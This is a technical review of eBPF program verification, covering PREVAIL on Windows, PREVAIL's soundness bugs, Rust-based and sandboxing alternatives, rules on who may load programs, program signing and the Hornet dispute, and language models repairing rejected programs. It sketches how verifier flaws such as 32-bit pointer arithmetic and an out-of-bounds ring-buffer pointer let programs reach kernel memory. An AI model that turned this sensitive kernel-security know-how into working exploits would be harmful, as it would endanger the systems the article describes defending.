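PREVAIL's code is no longer small. Coveralls (2026) counted 14,847 relevant lines at the time of that release. The Linux verifier had more than 22,000 lines in version 6.11, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Coveralls leaves out lines that tests can't execute, such as comments. Much of the work in either analyser is describing helpers, program types and context structures, which a better method for tracking numbers doesn't remove.

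### From bytecode to a Windows driver

When Microsoft announced eBPF for Windows in May 2021, it placed PREVAIL in a protected process outside the kernel. The kernel accepts the result because the process runs code signed with a key the kernel trusts. The analysis doesn't use kernel memory, which avoids PREVAIL's memory problem. Microsoft's *Progress on making eBPF work on Windows* (2021) reported that, by November 2021, PREVAIL could verify every program the developers had found that used supported hooks and helpers.

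After verification, a JIT compiler from the uBPF project can translate the bytecode to machine code. Debug builds can also interpret the bytecode, but release builds omit the interpreter because it is less secure, according to the eBPF for Windows documentation.

Many Windows machines can't use the JIT compiler because of hypervisor-enforced code integrity (HVCI). A hypervisor is software that runs beneath the operating system and controls its access to memory. With HVCI, the hypervisor lets the kernel run code only after checking the code's signature. JIT-compiled code has no signature, so it can't run in the kernel.

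Microsoft (2022) describes a way to produce signed code in advance:

1. PREVAIL checks the compiled eBPF program.
2. A tool turns each bytecode instruction into an equivalent C statement, with variables in place of the eBPF registers, and adds the code that Windows needs to load a driver.
3. The ordinary Windows driver tools compile the C file into a native driver.
4. The developer has the driver signed and installs it.

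Loading an eBPF program as a native driver changes which code has to be trusted. The Linux kernel checks the bytecode itself, so a bug in Clang can't bypass the verifier. A Windows kernel that loads a native driver receives only machine code and a signature, so it depends on someone having run PREVAIL and on the C translator and compiler preserving what PREVAIL checked. Microsoft suggested that a service could verify the bytecode and generate the driver, which would prevent a developer from skipping the check.

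Signing also makes updates slower. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* requires new drivers to go through the company's hardware compatibility programme. Since an April 2026 update, Windows no longer trusts drivers signed under an older programme by default. To change a tracing program on a machine with HVCI, an administrator needs a newly signed driver, whereas on Linux they can load the new bytecode immediately.

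The project was slow to offer signed releases. eBPF for Windows' *Release Process*, an undated guide for the project's developers, describes its releases as "not production signed". Scorpio Software's *Introduction to eBPF for Windows* tells users of version 0.20 to use a virtual machine in test-signing mode, which accepts drivers without a trusted certificate. In April 2025, Cilium added Windows support to its Go library but called the port "still very new". A later release of the library that year required version 0.21.0 of eBPF for Windows. These accounts describe a project for testing and development, but none is recent enough to show its status in late 2026.

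### PREVAIL's own soundness bugs

On 2 September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-53706* (2026) disclosed that PREVAIL accepted 32-bit addition and subtraction on pointers. Such an instruction clears the upper half of the register, which destroys a 64-bit address:

```
r1 = address of a map value     ffff8881 00402010
w1 += 4                         00000000 00402014
*(u8 *)(r1 + 0) = 0             PREVAIL: byte 4 of the map value
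```

The write goes to an unrelated address, where it may crash the machine. The Linux verifier rejects the addition. The error affected every version of PREVAIL before 0.2.4.

OSV rates the bug's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and mentions unprivileged users on kernels that let them load programs. But Linux kernels don't use PREVAIL, so the bug endangers systems that do, such as eBPF for Windows. With HVCI on, an attacker would also need to get the resulting driver signed. OpenCVE (2026) listed no known exploitation on 3 September.

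Version 0.2.4 also fixed two related errors. In OSV's *CVE-2026-53670*, PREVAIL failed to update a pointer's offset after an addition if the register could hold more than one type of pointer. Joins create such registers, so this bug results from PREVAIL's design. In OSV's *CVE-2026-53671*, PREVAIL ignored writes to the context. A program could overwrite `ctx->data` with any number, load it back as a packet pointer, and use it to access memory.

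Gershuni and colleagues had proved that every program their analysis accepts is safe, but the proof is about a simplified language and doesn't cover the code that Windows relies on. The simplified language has no 32-bit instructions, and its packet pointers sit in registers that a program can't change. Two of the three bugs involve features that it leaves out. Derri and colleagues wrote that PREVAIL "should be sound by design", and noted that few people had examined it.

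### Comparing the two verdicts

If one analyser accepts a program that the other rejects, either the first has missed a danger or the second has rejected a safe program. The Linux verifier was too imprecise for the nine programs from the project histories, while PREVAIL was unsound on the program with 32-bit pointer arithmetic.

The choice of programs determines which errors a comparison can find. Published programs have usually passed the Linux verifier and are mostly safe, so they mainly reveal false rejections by PREVAIL. Finding cases where an analyser wrongly accepts a program requires unsafe test programs, such as those a fuzzer generates. The analysers also disagree on some programs because their rules differ. For example, PREVAIL forbids subtracting two pointers to map values of the same size because it can't tell whether they point to the same value.

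Agreement between PREVAIL and the Linux verifier is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on handwritten descriptions of helpers. The February 2026 release of PREVAIL corrected its descriptions of eight helpers that can change the packet. The descriptions lacked the flag that invalidates old packet pointers. Missing flags in helper declarations also caused CVE-2026-45903 in Linux. If both descriptions of a helper contain the same mistake, both analysers can accept the same unsafe program.

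*prevail 0.1.1* on Docs.rs describes a third implementation, a Rust version of PREVAIL that aims to behave like the C++ original. Comparing the two could reveal coding mistakes, but a faithful copy would also reproduce any error in the original's rules, so it would not be an independent check on them.

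## Relying on a safe language or run-time isolation instead

Like the Linux verifier, PREVAIL is a static analyser for eBPF bytecode. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) argues that no such analyser will be enough. It proposes retiring the verifier and writing kernel extensions in Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Other researchers keep the verifier but add run-time barriers that limit the damage when it accepts an unsafe program.

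### The case against the verifier

Jia, Sahu and colleagues searched the kernel's commit history for security-related fixes from 2021 and 2022 and found 40 bugs, 22 in the verifier and 18 in helpers. Six of the seven out-of-bounds accesses and all five leaks of kernel addresses came from the verifier, while six of the seven null-pointer errors came from helpers.

The verifier and the set of helpers were both growing. Support for function calls alone had added 500 lines to the verifier, and developers were adding about fifty helpers every two years. According to the researchers, when the verifier's limits make a task hard to write in eBPF, developers move it into a helper, where the verifier no longer checks it. Some helpers only run a loop, compare two strings or convert text to a number, which ordinary languages can do without the kernel's help.

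Two demonstrations support the argument. The first is the null-pointer crash in `bpf_sys_bpf`, caused by a bug (CVE-2022-2785) that attackers could also have used to read arbitrary kernel memory. The second is a program that nested calls to `bpf_loop` while holding an RCU read lock, which keeps the kernel from freeing objects that the program may still be reading. The researchers ran it for 800 seconds, more than long enough for the kernel to report a stall.

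Defenders of the verifier can reply that the crash happened in C code that a Rust program would also have to call. A Rust wrapper around the helper could keep out the null pointer only if it were written correctly, and the same is true of the declarations that the verifier uses. The 800-second run shows that `bpf_loop` lacks a time limit, but kernel developers could add one without giving up static checks, as they later did for `may_goto`. Arenas and iterators also let programmers write more of their code in eBPF and less in helpers. The count of 40 bugs is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many bugs a Rust-based system of the same size and age would have had.

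The point about growth is harder to answer, because arenas and iterators each required new code in the verifier.

### Rex: a compiler in place of the verifier

The idea of protecting a kernel by writing its extensions in a safe language goes back to SPIN, a 1995 operating system that used Modula-3. Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap note in *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* that SPIN's users could move a whole web server into the kernel, which eBPF doesn't allow because its programs can't read files or wait for input. But few people adopted such systems, since doing so meant switching to a new operating system and learning a new language.

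Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, bring the approach to Linux, which already supports Rust. They collected 72 commits in which the developers of Cilium, the load balancer Katran and the Rust library Aya changed a safe eBPF program because the verifier rejected it. Most often, in 27 cases, developers split up or simplified a program that was too complex. In 22 cases, they rewrote the source to make the compiler produce different bytecode, and nine cases involved verifier bugs. The researchers found the commits by keyword, so the numbers don't show how often developers run into such problems.

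Rust lets programmers switch off some of the compiler's checks in blocks marked `unsafe`. Rex's build tools reject these blocks. They also reject a few functions that Rust considers safe, such as `core::mem::forget`, because a program could use them to keep a lock or a reference forever.

A library of about 3,500 lines, called the kernel crate, connects the program to the kernel. Of those lines, 360 are unsafe because they deal directly with C code. The library presents a packet as a slice, a Rust type that stores an address and a length. In a Rex version of `count_ports`, the programmer could read `packet[14 + len + 2]` without first checking the address against `end`. The compiler adds a bounds check, and the program panics (stops with an error) if the index is too large.

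When a program panics, Rex removes it from the kernel, along with its maps and any other Rex programs that use those maps. A 60-byte packet whose header-length field contains 15 would make this version of `count_ports` try to read past the end of the packet and panic, so anyone who could send the machine such a packet could switch off the counter. The programmer can prevent this by testing the length, but the Rust compiler, unlike the Linux verifier, doesn't require the test.

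Rex handles three other dangers mainly at run time:

- **Unreleased locks and references.** Normally, the compiler inserts the code that releases them. For panics, Rex keeps a list of everything the program holds and releases it. It doesn't run clean-up code written by the programmer, because that code might panic too.
- **Stack overflow.** Rex programs run on a separate 32-kilobyte stack, half of which Rex reserves for helpers and for handling panics. The compiler adds up a program's stack use in advance if it can. If the program contains recursive or indirect calls, it checks the stack before each call instead.
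- **Endless loops.** A timer on each processor regularly interrupts whatever is running. If a Rex program has exceeded its time limit, the timer changes the saved address of the next instruction so that the program resumes in the panic handler. During a helper call, Rex waits for the helper to return, because stopping it halfway could leave kernel data inconsistent.

The timer can't stop programs that themselves run inside a hardware interrupt, and Rex isn't meant for those.

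To test Rex, Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC, an eBPF program that answers Memcached requests from inside the kernel:

| | eBPF | Rex |
|---|---|---|
| BMC's source code | 513 lines of C in seven programs | 326 lines of Rust |
| BMC's requests per second on eight cores | 1.92 million | 1.98 million |
| Running an empty program | 42.1 ns | 42.6 ns |
| Taking and releasing a lock | 130.4 ns | 183.1 ns |

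Memcached without BMC handled 365,000 requests per second. The eBPF version loses time passing data between its seven programs, which the Rex version doesn't need to do, so Rex's small lead over eBPF doesn't show that its run-time checks add no delay. Map lookups were 2 to 4 nanoseconds slower in Rex, even when the researchers turned off an eBPF optimisation that Rex lacks. The evidence on ease of use is weaker, since it comes mostly from the researchers' own experience of writing the Rust version.

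### What Rex has to trust

With Rex, the kernel no longer depends on the verifier or the JIT compiler, but it depends on the Rust compiler, which is larger than the verifier. The kernel crate, Rex's run-time code and the kernel's helpers also have to be correct. Jia and colleagues argue that a compiler is easier to upgrade than a kernel, but existing programs don't benefit from a compiler upgrade until their developers rebuild them.

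The kernel receives a Rex program as machine code and can't tell whether the Rust compiler checked the source. In the 2023 proposal, a trusted compiler signs each program and the kernel checks the signature. The signing key must then be trusted too, as with native eBPF drivers on Windows. The 2025 paper describes how the kernel loads a program's machine code but mentions no signature check. It assumes that a trusted administrator loads the programs, and its design is meant to prevent mistakes rather than attacks.

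### KFlex: two kinds of memory

KFlex, from 2024, keeps the verifier but gives it less to prove. Dwivedi and colleagues distinguish memory that belongs to the kernel from memory that belongs to the extension. The verifier still checks how an extension uses kernel objects, because that use must follow complicated rules, such as releasing a socket after looking it up. The extension may access its own memory, called a heap, in any way that stays within the heap's bounds. KFlex enforces these bounds at run time by masking addresses, much as Linux does for arenas.

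The verifier's range analysis reduces the overhead of masking, because KFlex omits the mask when the analysis shows that a pointer can't leave the heap. In tests with several data structures, this removed an average of 76% of the masks that KFlex would otherwise have added when a program changed a pointer. The share removed ranged from all the masks in the linked-list operations to none in a hash-table lookup.

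To stop a long-running loop, KFlex makes the program read from a normally valid address on every iteration. When the program has run for too long, KFlex replaces the address with zero, so the next read fails and the kernel takes control. The verifier has already listed the kernel objects that the program can hold at that point, and KFlex releases them. KFlex detects long-running programs only to within seconds.

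The researchers compared these data structures with identical ones in an ordinary kernel module, which has no safety checks. On average, KFlex reduced throughput by 9% and increased latency by 31.7%. An optional mode that leaves reads unmasked lowers the latency overhead by a few percentage points, but lets programs read any kernel memory. In a complete application, the gain from avoiding user space outweighed the overhead. A version of Memcached running entirely in KFlex handled 2.3 to 3 times as many requests as ordinary Memcached.

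KFlex doesn't protect the kernel from verifier bugs. An error in the range analysis can still let a program write outside a map value, and it can also make KFlex omit a needed mask.

Several parts of KFlex have entered mainline Linux. Its designers chose not to require Rust because they wanted to support multiple languages, but they note that programmers could use Rust with KFlex to protect an extension's data from the extension's own bugs.

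### Sandboxes around verified programs

Other projects assume that the verifier will sometimes accept an unsafe program and try to contain it. Huang and colleagues compare them in their 2025 survey:

- SafeBPF and SandBPF mask the addresses that a program uses, so an out-of-bounds access lands back inside the program's own memory. SandBPF also restricts where the program can jump.
- MOAT uses Intel's Memory Protection Keys, which let the processor block access to chosen groups of memory pages. It also gives eBPF programs their own address spaces.
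- HIVE, for 64-bit Arm processors, moves a program's data into a separate region and uses hardware features to keep the program from accessing the rest of the kernel's memory directly.

Suppose the verifier records an offset as 0 when it is really 1,000, and the program writes at that offset from the start of a map value. Under SafeBPF, the write may damage the program's own data but can't reach the kernel's. MOAT and HIVE use processor features to keep the program out of kernel memory.

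These sandboxes offer much less protection if the program passes the bad address to a helper, because helpers run with the kernel's full access. The survey gives the example of CVE-2021-4204, in which a program reserves 64 bytes in a ring buffer, adds 128 to the pointer, and passes the result to `bpf_ringbuf_submit`. The helper's declaration gave no size for the memory, so the verifier didn't detect that the pointer was out of bounds. The helper makes the bad access, so a sandbox that checks only the program's own accesses can't block it. KFlex would not help either, because it relies on the same declaration. A Rust wrapper could prevent the error by accepting only the object that the reservation returned, which safe code can't shift by 128 bytes.

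Some sandboxes also check only which address a program accesses, not whether the kernel has already freed the object there. According to Jia and colleagues, SafeBPF prevents only memory errors, so it doesn't stop speculative execution attacks. Another sandbox, BeeBox, targets Spectre attacks, but it covers only two variants and requires developers to modify helpers by hand.

The survey is vague about how much overhead isolation adds. It describes the overhead of SafeBPF and SandBPF as modest, but its summary says that isolation has notable overhead. MOAT and HIVE also need particular processors.

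Run-time checks on only the memory accesses that analysis cannot prove safe would add less overhead than checking every access. Huang and colleagues found that 37 to 85 memory operations in public eBPF programs, or 1.6% to 3.7%, could not be fully proved safe. Checking only these would probably add little overhead, though developers would then have to trust the analysis that cleared the rest.

### Rust under the verifier's rules

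Programmers can also compile Rust to eBPF bytecode and let the verifier check it as usual, so the kernel doesn't have to trust the Rust compiler. But ordinary Rust often produces bytecode that the verifier rejects. Aya's developers had to write their own functions for copying and filling memory because the standard ones failed.

At a 2026 Linux kernel conference, Song presented changes that remove two obstacles. One was that an eBPF function could return only eight bytes, in r0, while Rust functions often return a result together with a marker for success or failure, which can take up 16 bytes. With LLVM 23, the compiler puts the other eight bytes in r2, and the verifier rejects a function that should return both halves but leaves r2 unset.

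The other obstacle is panics. Until now, a program that stopped early by calling the kernel function `bpf_throw` abandoned all its active functions, including any code that would have released a lock. The verifier therefore forbids `bpf_throw` while a program holds a lock or a reference. This rule is a serious problem for Rust, where an array access or an addition may panic. Song's exception mechanism, based on `bpf_unwind()`, can release these locks and references. Unlike Rex, it can run clean-up code written by the programmer, because the verifier has checked that code.

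Rust programs compiled to eBPF still have to stay within the verifier's limits. Jia and colleagues say their Rust version of BMC would fail verification if compiled to eBPF, because the verifier has trouble with the bytecode for slices and the program would be too complex.

The table shows how each approach divides the work:

| Approach | Load-time checks | Run-time checks | What must be trusted |
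|---|---|---|---|
| Linux eBPF, in C or Rust | memory accesses, calls, release of resources | limits on some loops, arena accesses | verifier, JIT compiler, helpers |
| Rex | a signature, in the 2023 proposal | slice bounds, running time, stack use in some programs | Rust compiler, signing key, kernel crate, Rex's run-time code, helpers |
| KFlex | use of kernel memory and kernel functions | accesses to the extension's heap, running time | verifier, KFlex's added code, JIT compiler, helpers |
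| SafeBPF, SandBPF | the verifier's usual checks | masks on the program's addresses | masking code, JIT compiler, helpers |
| MOAT, HIVE | the verifier's checks, though HIVE relies on them less | hardware limits on the memory a program can reach | processor, code that sets the limits, JIT compiler, helpers |

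## Deciding who may load programs

A kernel can also reduce the danger of a verifier bug by accepting programs from fewer people. When eBPF arrived in 2014, only administrators could load programs. Linux 4.4 let ordinary users load them too in January 2016, and six years later Linux 5.16 disabled this by default.

### Open for six years

In Linux 4.4, an ordinary user could load one type of eBPF program, a socket filter, which inspects packets arriving at the user's own sockets. Ordinary users could later load a second type, for the traffic of a group of processes, but attaching it still requires network administration rights. Linux 4.4 also introduced the setting `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled`. Setting it to 1 stops ordinary users from loading programs until the next reboot. Linux 5.13 added the value 2, which also stops them but lets an administrator change the setting back, and a build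 option that makes 2 the starting value. Linux 5.16 turned that option on by default.

Spectre was the developers' main reason for blocking ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default, but they were also catching up with the distributions. Red Hat's enterprise kernels already had this restriction. Debian made it the default in August 2021, and Ubuntu extended it to its older supported releases in March 2022.

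The maintainers had been losing interest in unprivileged eBPF for some time. In a 2019 mailing-list debate, Starovoitov suggested deprecating it, while Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, wanted to make it safer and open more of it to unprivileged users. The argument for keeping it is sandboxing. A browser shouldn't need administrative rights to restrict its own processes, because those rights make a successful attack on the browser more damaging. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program limit its own access to files, began as an eBPF design, but its author dropped eBPF before the kernel adopted Landlock. Gerhorst and colleagues built VeriFence partly to make unprivileged eBPF practical again. It removes most of the Spectre rejections but doesn't fix ordinary verifier bugs.

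### The choices an administrator has

By default, loading an eBPF program requires either full administrative rights or `CAP_BPF`, a narrower permission that Linux 5.8 split off in 2020. In addition to `CAP_BPF`, tracing programs need `CAP_PERFMON`, and networking programs such as `count_ports` need at least `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. A monitoring service can hold these permissions without being able to, say, mount disks or load kernel modules.

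This doesn't work in a container with its own user namespace, because a process that is root inside the container has no special rights outside it, and the kernel ignores a `CAP_BPF` that is valid only inside. BPF tokens, added in Linux 6.9, let an administrator delegate part of the permission. The administrator mounts a BPF file system for the container and lists the commands, map types, program types and attachment types that it may use. A process in the container obtains a token from that file system and passes it with each `bpf` call. The token limits which kinds of program the process can load, but a tracing program loaded with one can still observe the whole machine.

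Classic BPF remains open to everyone. Any process can install a seccomp filter if it first gives up the ability to gain privileges by starting other programs. On Android, these filters are the only BPF programs the system loads at run time, according to a reader's comment in LWN's *Comments on "Securing BPF programs before and after verification"* (2025).

How much a verifier bug is worth to an attacker depends on which of these doors is open:

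| Who may load eBPF | What the attacker needs first | What the bug adds |
|---|---|---|
| every user | any account, or a hijacked application | control of the kernel |
| holders of `CAP_BPF` | a service with that permission | control of the kernel |
| containers with a token | a process in such a container | control of the host and all its containers |
| administrators | root | often nothing |
| nobody (classic filters only) | any account | nothing, since these filters bypass the eBPF verifier |

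In the last case an attacker can still look for bugs in the older checker or the JIT compiler, or use the filter to mislead the branch predictor.

Root usually gains nothing from a verifier bug because root can already load a kernel module, which no verifier checks. But many machines with secure boot accept only signed modules, even from root. On these machines, a verifier bug lets root bypass a restriction that the owner set deliberately, so owners want eBPF programs to need a signature too.

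### Why a signature on the file fails

A signature normally covers a fixed string of bytes. The author encrypts a hash of the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* explains that this does not work for eBPF, because a program's bytes change between when the developer builds it and when the kernel loads it.

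In `count_ports`, the loader has to write the file descriptor of `port_count` into the bytecode, and that number may be 5 on one run and 7 on the next. A tracing program that reads fields of kernel structures needs more changes, because field offsets differ between kernels and the loader looks them up on the running machine. References to kfuncs also depend on the running kernel. So nobody can sign the final program in advance, and a signature on the original bytecode no longer matches once the loader has changed it.

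The solution that Linux adopted is to sign a program that makes these changes instead of the program that needs them. KP Singh's version, which entered Linux 6.18 in 2025, works like this:

1. On the developer's machine, the tool `bpftool` generates a loader, a small eBPF program that makes the same `bpf` calls an ordinary process would make. It packs the bytecode of `count_ports`, the description of `port_count` and the list of pending changes into a separate block of data, the metadata.
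2. `bpftool` writes a hash of the metadata into the loader's instructions and signs the loader.
3. On the target machine, a process copies the metadata into a map and freezes it, so that no application can alter it. The map is also tied to the loader's own hash, which keeps other eBPF programs out.
4. The process submits the loader with its signature. The kernel checks the signature against a keyring, a store of trusted public keys, and the verifier checks the loader like any other program.
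5. The loader runs. It hashes the metadata and stops if the result is wrong. Otherwise it creates the map, makes the changes and loads `count_ports`, which the verifier then checks as well.

The loader can be signed because its own instructions never change. It needs no information about kernel structures and refers to the metadata map by its position in a list, not by a descriptor.

The kernel rejects programs with bad signatures but still loads unsigned ones, according to the Linux kernel commit. It leaves a Linux security module (LSM) to refuse unsigned programs at a hook in the loading process. The kernel documentation includes a short eBPF program that does this. The example admits any program signed with a system key, admits those signed with a user key only if the key is on a list, and logs every decision.

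### The dispute over Hornet

That hook runs during step 4, before the loader compares the hashes in step 5. If somebody has tampered with the metadata, the security module records the load as permitted before it fails.

*BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025) reports that Blaise Boscaccy of Microsoft wanted the kernel to check the loader and the metadata together before the LSM hook runs. Singh asked which security policy needed this, since an administrator could already deny every unsigned program. Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, had no single policy in mind but replied that users should be able to write their own. Starovoitov compared the signed loader to a self-extracting archive, where one signature covers the archive and nobody signs the unpacked files again. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, objected that the code that loads kernel modules is part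 of the kernel, whereas a generated eBPF loader is not.

If every loader is correct, the two schemes let the same programs in, and Boscaccy's only improves the log. Moore's better argument is about faulty loaders. A company that buys a signed eBPF product as a binary has to trust that its loader compares the hashes. With a faulty loader, the kernel would run altered code even though the signature was valid. Moore (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, points out that administrators would have to examine every loader for such mistakes.

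Boscaccy had first proposed putting the check in a separate security module, Hornet, but the eBPF maintainers had rejected it by May 2025. After Starovoitov refused the later patches too, Boscaccy went back to Hornet. The Linux kernel documentation page *Hornet* describes the module as intended for users who need strict audit trails. In May 2026 Singh offered a compromise, *Signed BPF + IPE Policies*, which adds a second hook that security modules reach only after the metadata has passed. But by then Moore had Hornet in linux-next, the tree where developers test changes before they go to Torvalds, and in early June Torvalds ordered it removed. "I'm not ever going to pull it," he wrote, citing the eBPF developers' rejection.

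In the same thread, Torvalds (2026) said he was not competent to choose between two ways of verifying a chain of hashes, so he had to defer to the maintainers. They objected that Hornet reads eBPF maps, which they regard as internal to their code. Torvalds also saw no point in a security module checking whether a signature was valid, since a program with an invalid signature never loads. This point addresses the complaint about logs but not the one about faulty loaders.

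Six days later, Daniel Borkmann proposed that the kernel check the metadata itself, before the hook. The signature now covers the loader's instructions followed by the contents of the metadata map, and the loader no longer contains checking code that could be wrong. In *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, Moore (2026) was surprised, because Boscaccy had proposed essentially the same thing the previous September. In *Verify signed loader metadata at load time*, Starovoitov (2026) maintained that Boscaccy's version was flawed because the kernel could check one map and the loader could then use another that somebody had swapped in. Borkmann's patches look up each map once, so the loader uses the same object that the kernel checked.

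patchwork-bot+netdevbpf (2026), the kernel's automatic patch tracker, records that Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi applied the sixth version to the eBPF development tree on 8 July 2026. On the usual schedule that leads to Linux 7.3. Hornet lost, but its main demand is now part of the design. The cost falls on anyone who signed programs for 6.18, because Moore notes that the new kernel doesn't accept the old signatures.

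### Signed programs as emergency patches

Signed loading has since become the basis for blocking attacks on known kernel flaws until the machine can restart with a corrected kernel. In *shirudo*, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki give the example of Cloudflare, which updates and reboots its edge servers in a four-week cycle. When the CopyFail flaw became public in May 2026, the company blocked it with an eBPF security program, which still took 26 to 30 hours to reach every machine.

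Shirudo, a system OpenAI and Cisco released in November 2026, distributes small eBPF programs called shields. *Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026) describes how a shield reaches a machine. An engineer builds the shield, signs it and publishes it in a software registry. Each machine fetches it, checks the signature, loads it without rebooting and records the load in its TPM, a security chip that can sign statements about what the machine has done. The operator can later compare this record with the list of published shields. Machines don't accept incoming connections for updates, so there is no open update port to attack.

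It is uncertain how many flaws a shield can stop. Fastabend and colleagues tried 489 published vulnerabilities and got working detectors for 317. The verifier rejected 34 detectors, and 22 failed because the kernel function they needed to attach to was missing from the compiled kernel. So far only 30 have become tested blocks, often with side effects. For instance, forbidding the creation of one kind of socket can stop CopyFail, but the flaw is much deeper in the code and legitimate programs may need that socket. In an earlier talk, which LinuxBot summarises in *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF*, Fastabend asked for more hooks.

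Shirudo is also hard to adopt. It needs a specially patched kernel, and its own builders ran the successful test in the launch announcement, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* points out. Cruzado's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* adds that on a machine where shirudo enforces its rules, Cilium's eBPF networking won't start and the security tools Tetragon and Falco can't load their eBPF programs.

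### Keeping root out

An eBPF security program is of little use if an attacker who has become root can disable it. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer who also works on systemd, raised this problem at a 2026 kernel summit, according to Tux Machines' *LWN on Linux Kernel*. An attacker may be able to disable the program by killing the process that loaded it, unless someone has pinned the program. An attacker can also leave the program running and change the data in its maps. Brauner wants the kernel to prevent both.

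During boot, before any attacker can be root, shirudo loads an eBPF security program that decides whether to allow each later `bpf` call, including root's. The trusted keys are in a new keyring, which the kernel seals by default while it is still empty. To add a key, the owner has to start the machine with a special boot option, and systemd seals the keyring again once the key is in. Shirudo also labels its own files, its shields and their attachments. Only a program with the label can access anything that has it, and only shirudo can assign the label.

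These measures cover only one way of getting code into the kernel. If root can still load an unsigned kernel module or boot a different kernel, the labels and the sealed keyring don't help, so the scheme also depends on module signing and secure boot. The TPM record is useful because it makes a change of keys visible afterwards, even to someone who no longer trusts the machine.

### What a signature replaces

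The original packet filters let the kernel run code from untrusted users. Some developers still see the verifier as a defense against such code. One contributor to the mailing-list thread *An opinion about Linux security* writes that "eBPF has been accepted because of these restrictions" and calls the verifier's strictness the only protection against malicious programs. On a machine that accepts only signed programs, or only programs from its administrator, malicious programs should no longer reach the verifier. It then mostly checks programs written by competent people who make mistakes.

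Signing a program doesn't reveal those mistakes. According to the kernel documentation, a signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety", and a signed program is not exempt from any check. The verifier still rejects a validly signed `count_ports` that lacks its second bounds test.

Requiring signed programs makes a verifier bug less dangerous, because an attacker can no longer simply write and load a program that triggers it. The attacker has to find an approved program that happens to trigger the bug and then steer that program from outside, for example with packets, which is possible but much harder. If the attacker steals the signing key or gets into the build system, however, the verifier is again the only defense.

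Signing a program also doesn't cover code that the program later reads as data. If a company signed a Lua interpreter built with BPF Capsule, applications could later put unsigned scripts into its maps, and the interpreter would run them in the kernel. Software such as Cilium generates eBPF programs on the machine where they run, so nobody can sign them beforehand. Singh (2025) concludes in *Signed BPF programs* that policies will have to trust the software that generates or loads such programs. The administrator then approves a generator without seeing the programs it will produce.

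## Admitting programs written by language models

Language models now write eBPF programs too, often in an automated loop. The model receives a task and writes C or Rust source. A script then compiles the source and tries to load the program. If the compiler or the verifier rejects it, the script sends the error log back to the model, which writes a new version. The loop ends when a program loads and passes any tests the operator has set, or when the attempts run out. KEN, a 2023 system that its developers presented at a 2024 workshop as Kgent, used such feedback to turn plain-English requests into eBPF programs.

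The error log is the weak point of this loop. *BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026) reports that Alexei Starovoitov told a 2026 kernel summit that eBPF was the only kind of code he had seen models give up on instead of producing something. Coding agents work best when they quickly learn what went wrong, but an eBPF developer often has to boot a virtual machine to test a change, and the cause of a rejection is hard to find in the verifier's pages of output.

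### What the error log leaves out

Zheng and colleagues measured how little information a rejection provides. They collected 936 reports of rejected programs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, rebuilt the programs they could with one compiler, and loaded them into Linux 6.15. The verifier rejected 235 of the rebuilt programs.

The program had a bug in 191 cases. In the other 44, the source was correct and the fix was in the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). Developers probably see different proportions in daily work, because some of the cases come from kernel tests that are wrong on purpose, and the sample excludes false rejections that a newer verifier had already fixed.

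For 47% of the rejections, the kernel returned only the error code EINVAL, "invalid argument". The message at the end of the log is more specific, but one message can have many causes. "Invalid mem access 'scalar'", which means the program used a plain number as an address, ended 28 logs and had nine causes. "Invalid access to packet", the message that `count_ports` produces without its second bounds test, ended 26 logs and had five causes.

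One of the programs sets a pointer to a packet's UDP header in two branches, one for IPv4 and one for IPv6. It then compares the pointer with the end of the packet and reads the port. When the compiler merged the branches, it left a plain number in the register, and the verifier reported an error at the read. A programmer who looks at that line finds a correct bounds check just above it.

The researchers' tool, bpfix, uses the register states in the log. It determines what the verifier had to prove at the rejected instruction, looks for the point where that proof was lost, and prints the matching source lines. In this example, it reports that the register changed from a packet pointer to a number.

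Zheng and colleagues built 75 repair tasks, 35 of them from open-source projects such as Cilium, to test whether bpfix reports help models. Each model received a faulty program with either the raw verifier log or the bpfix report. A repair counted only if the program loaded and passed tests of its behavior.

| Model | Raw log | bpfix report | Raw log, one retry | bpfix report, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
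| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 (29%) | 38 (51%) | 30 (40%) | 44 (59%) |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 (37%) | 38 (51%) | 47 (63%) | 52 (69%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 (11%) | 0 | 10 (13%) |

The report raised first-attempt success by 11 to 21 percentage points. For GLM 5.2, however, a second attempt with the raw log helped more than a better report on the first. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, so the range of 0 to 37% for raw logs is weak evidence of what the best models can do.

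### The kernel's own repair test

Kernel developers tested stronger language models when they redesigned the verifier's error reports for Linux 7.3. One test program keeps a packet pointer across a function call that may move the packet, then writes through it. The old log ended with "R7 invalid mem access 'scalar'". The new report shows where register R7 received the packet pointer, marks the call that made it invalid, and includes a suggestion to load the pointer again.

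Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi, who wrote the change, describes the test in the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*. The test used 20 rejected programs from the kernel's tests and 15 model settings, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each prompt contained a source excerpt without its comments and either the old or the new log, and each answer was graded from 0 to 4. With the new log, the share of complete repairs rose from 72.1% to 82.2%, and the total cost fell by 14%. The share of answers that were at least probably right stayed near 97%. These figures come from an earlier version of the patches and include two cases that the merged version doesn't cover.

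Stronger models explain only part of the gap between 97% here and 37% in the other study. GLM 5.1, a close relative of GLM 5.2, reached 100% in this test with the old log, or 63% counting only complete repairs. The difference in method matters more, because Dwivedi's test graded proposed fixes without loading them, whereas Zheng and colleagues compiled, loaded and ran them. The kernel's tests are also short and public, so the models may have seen them in training.

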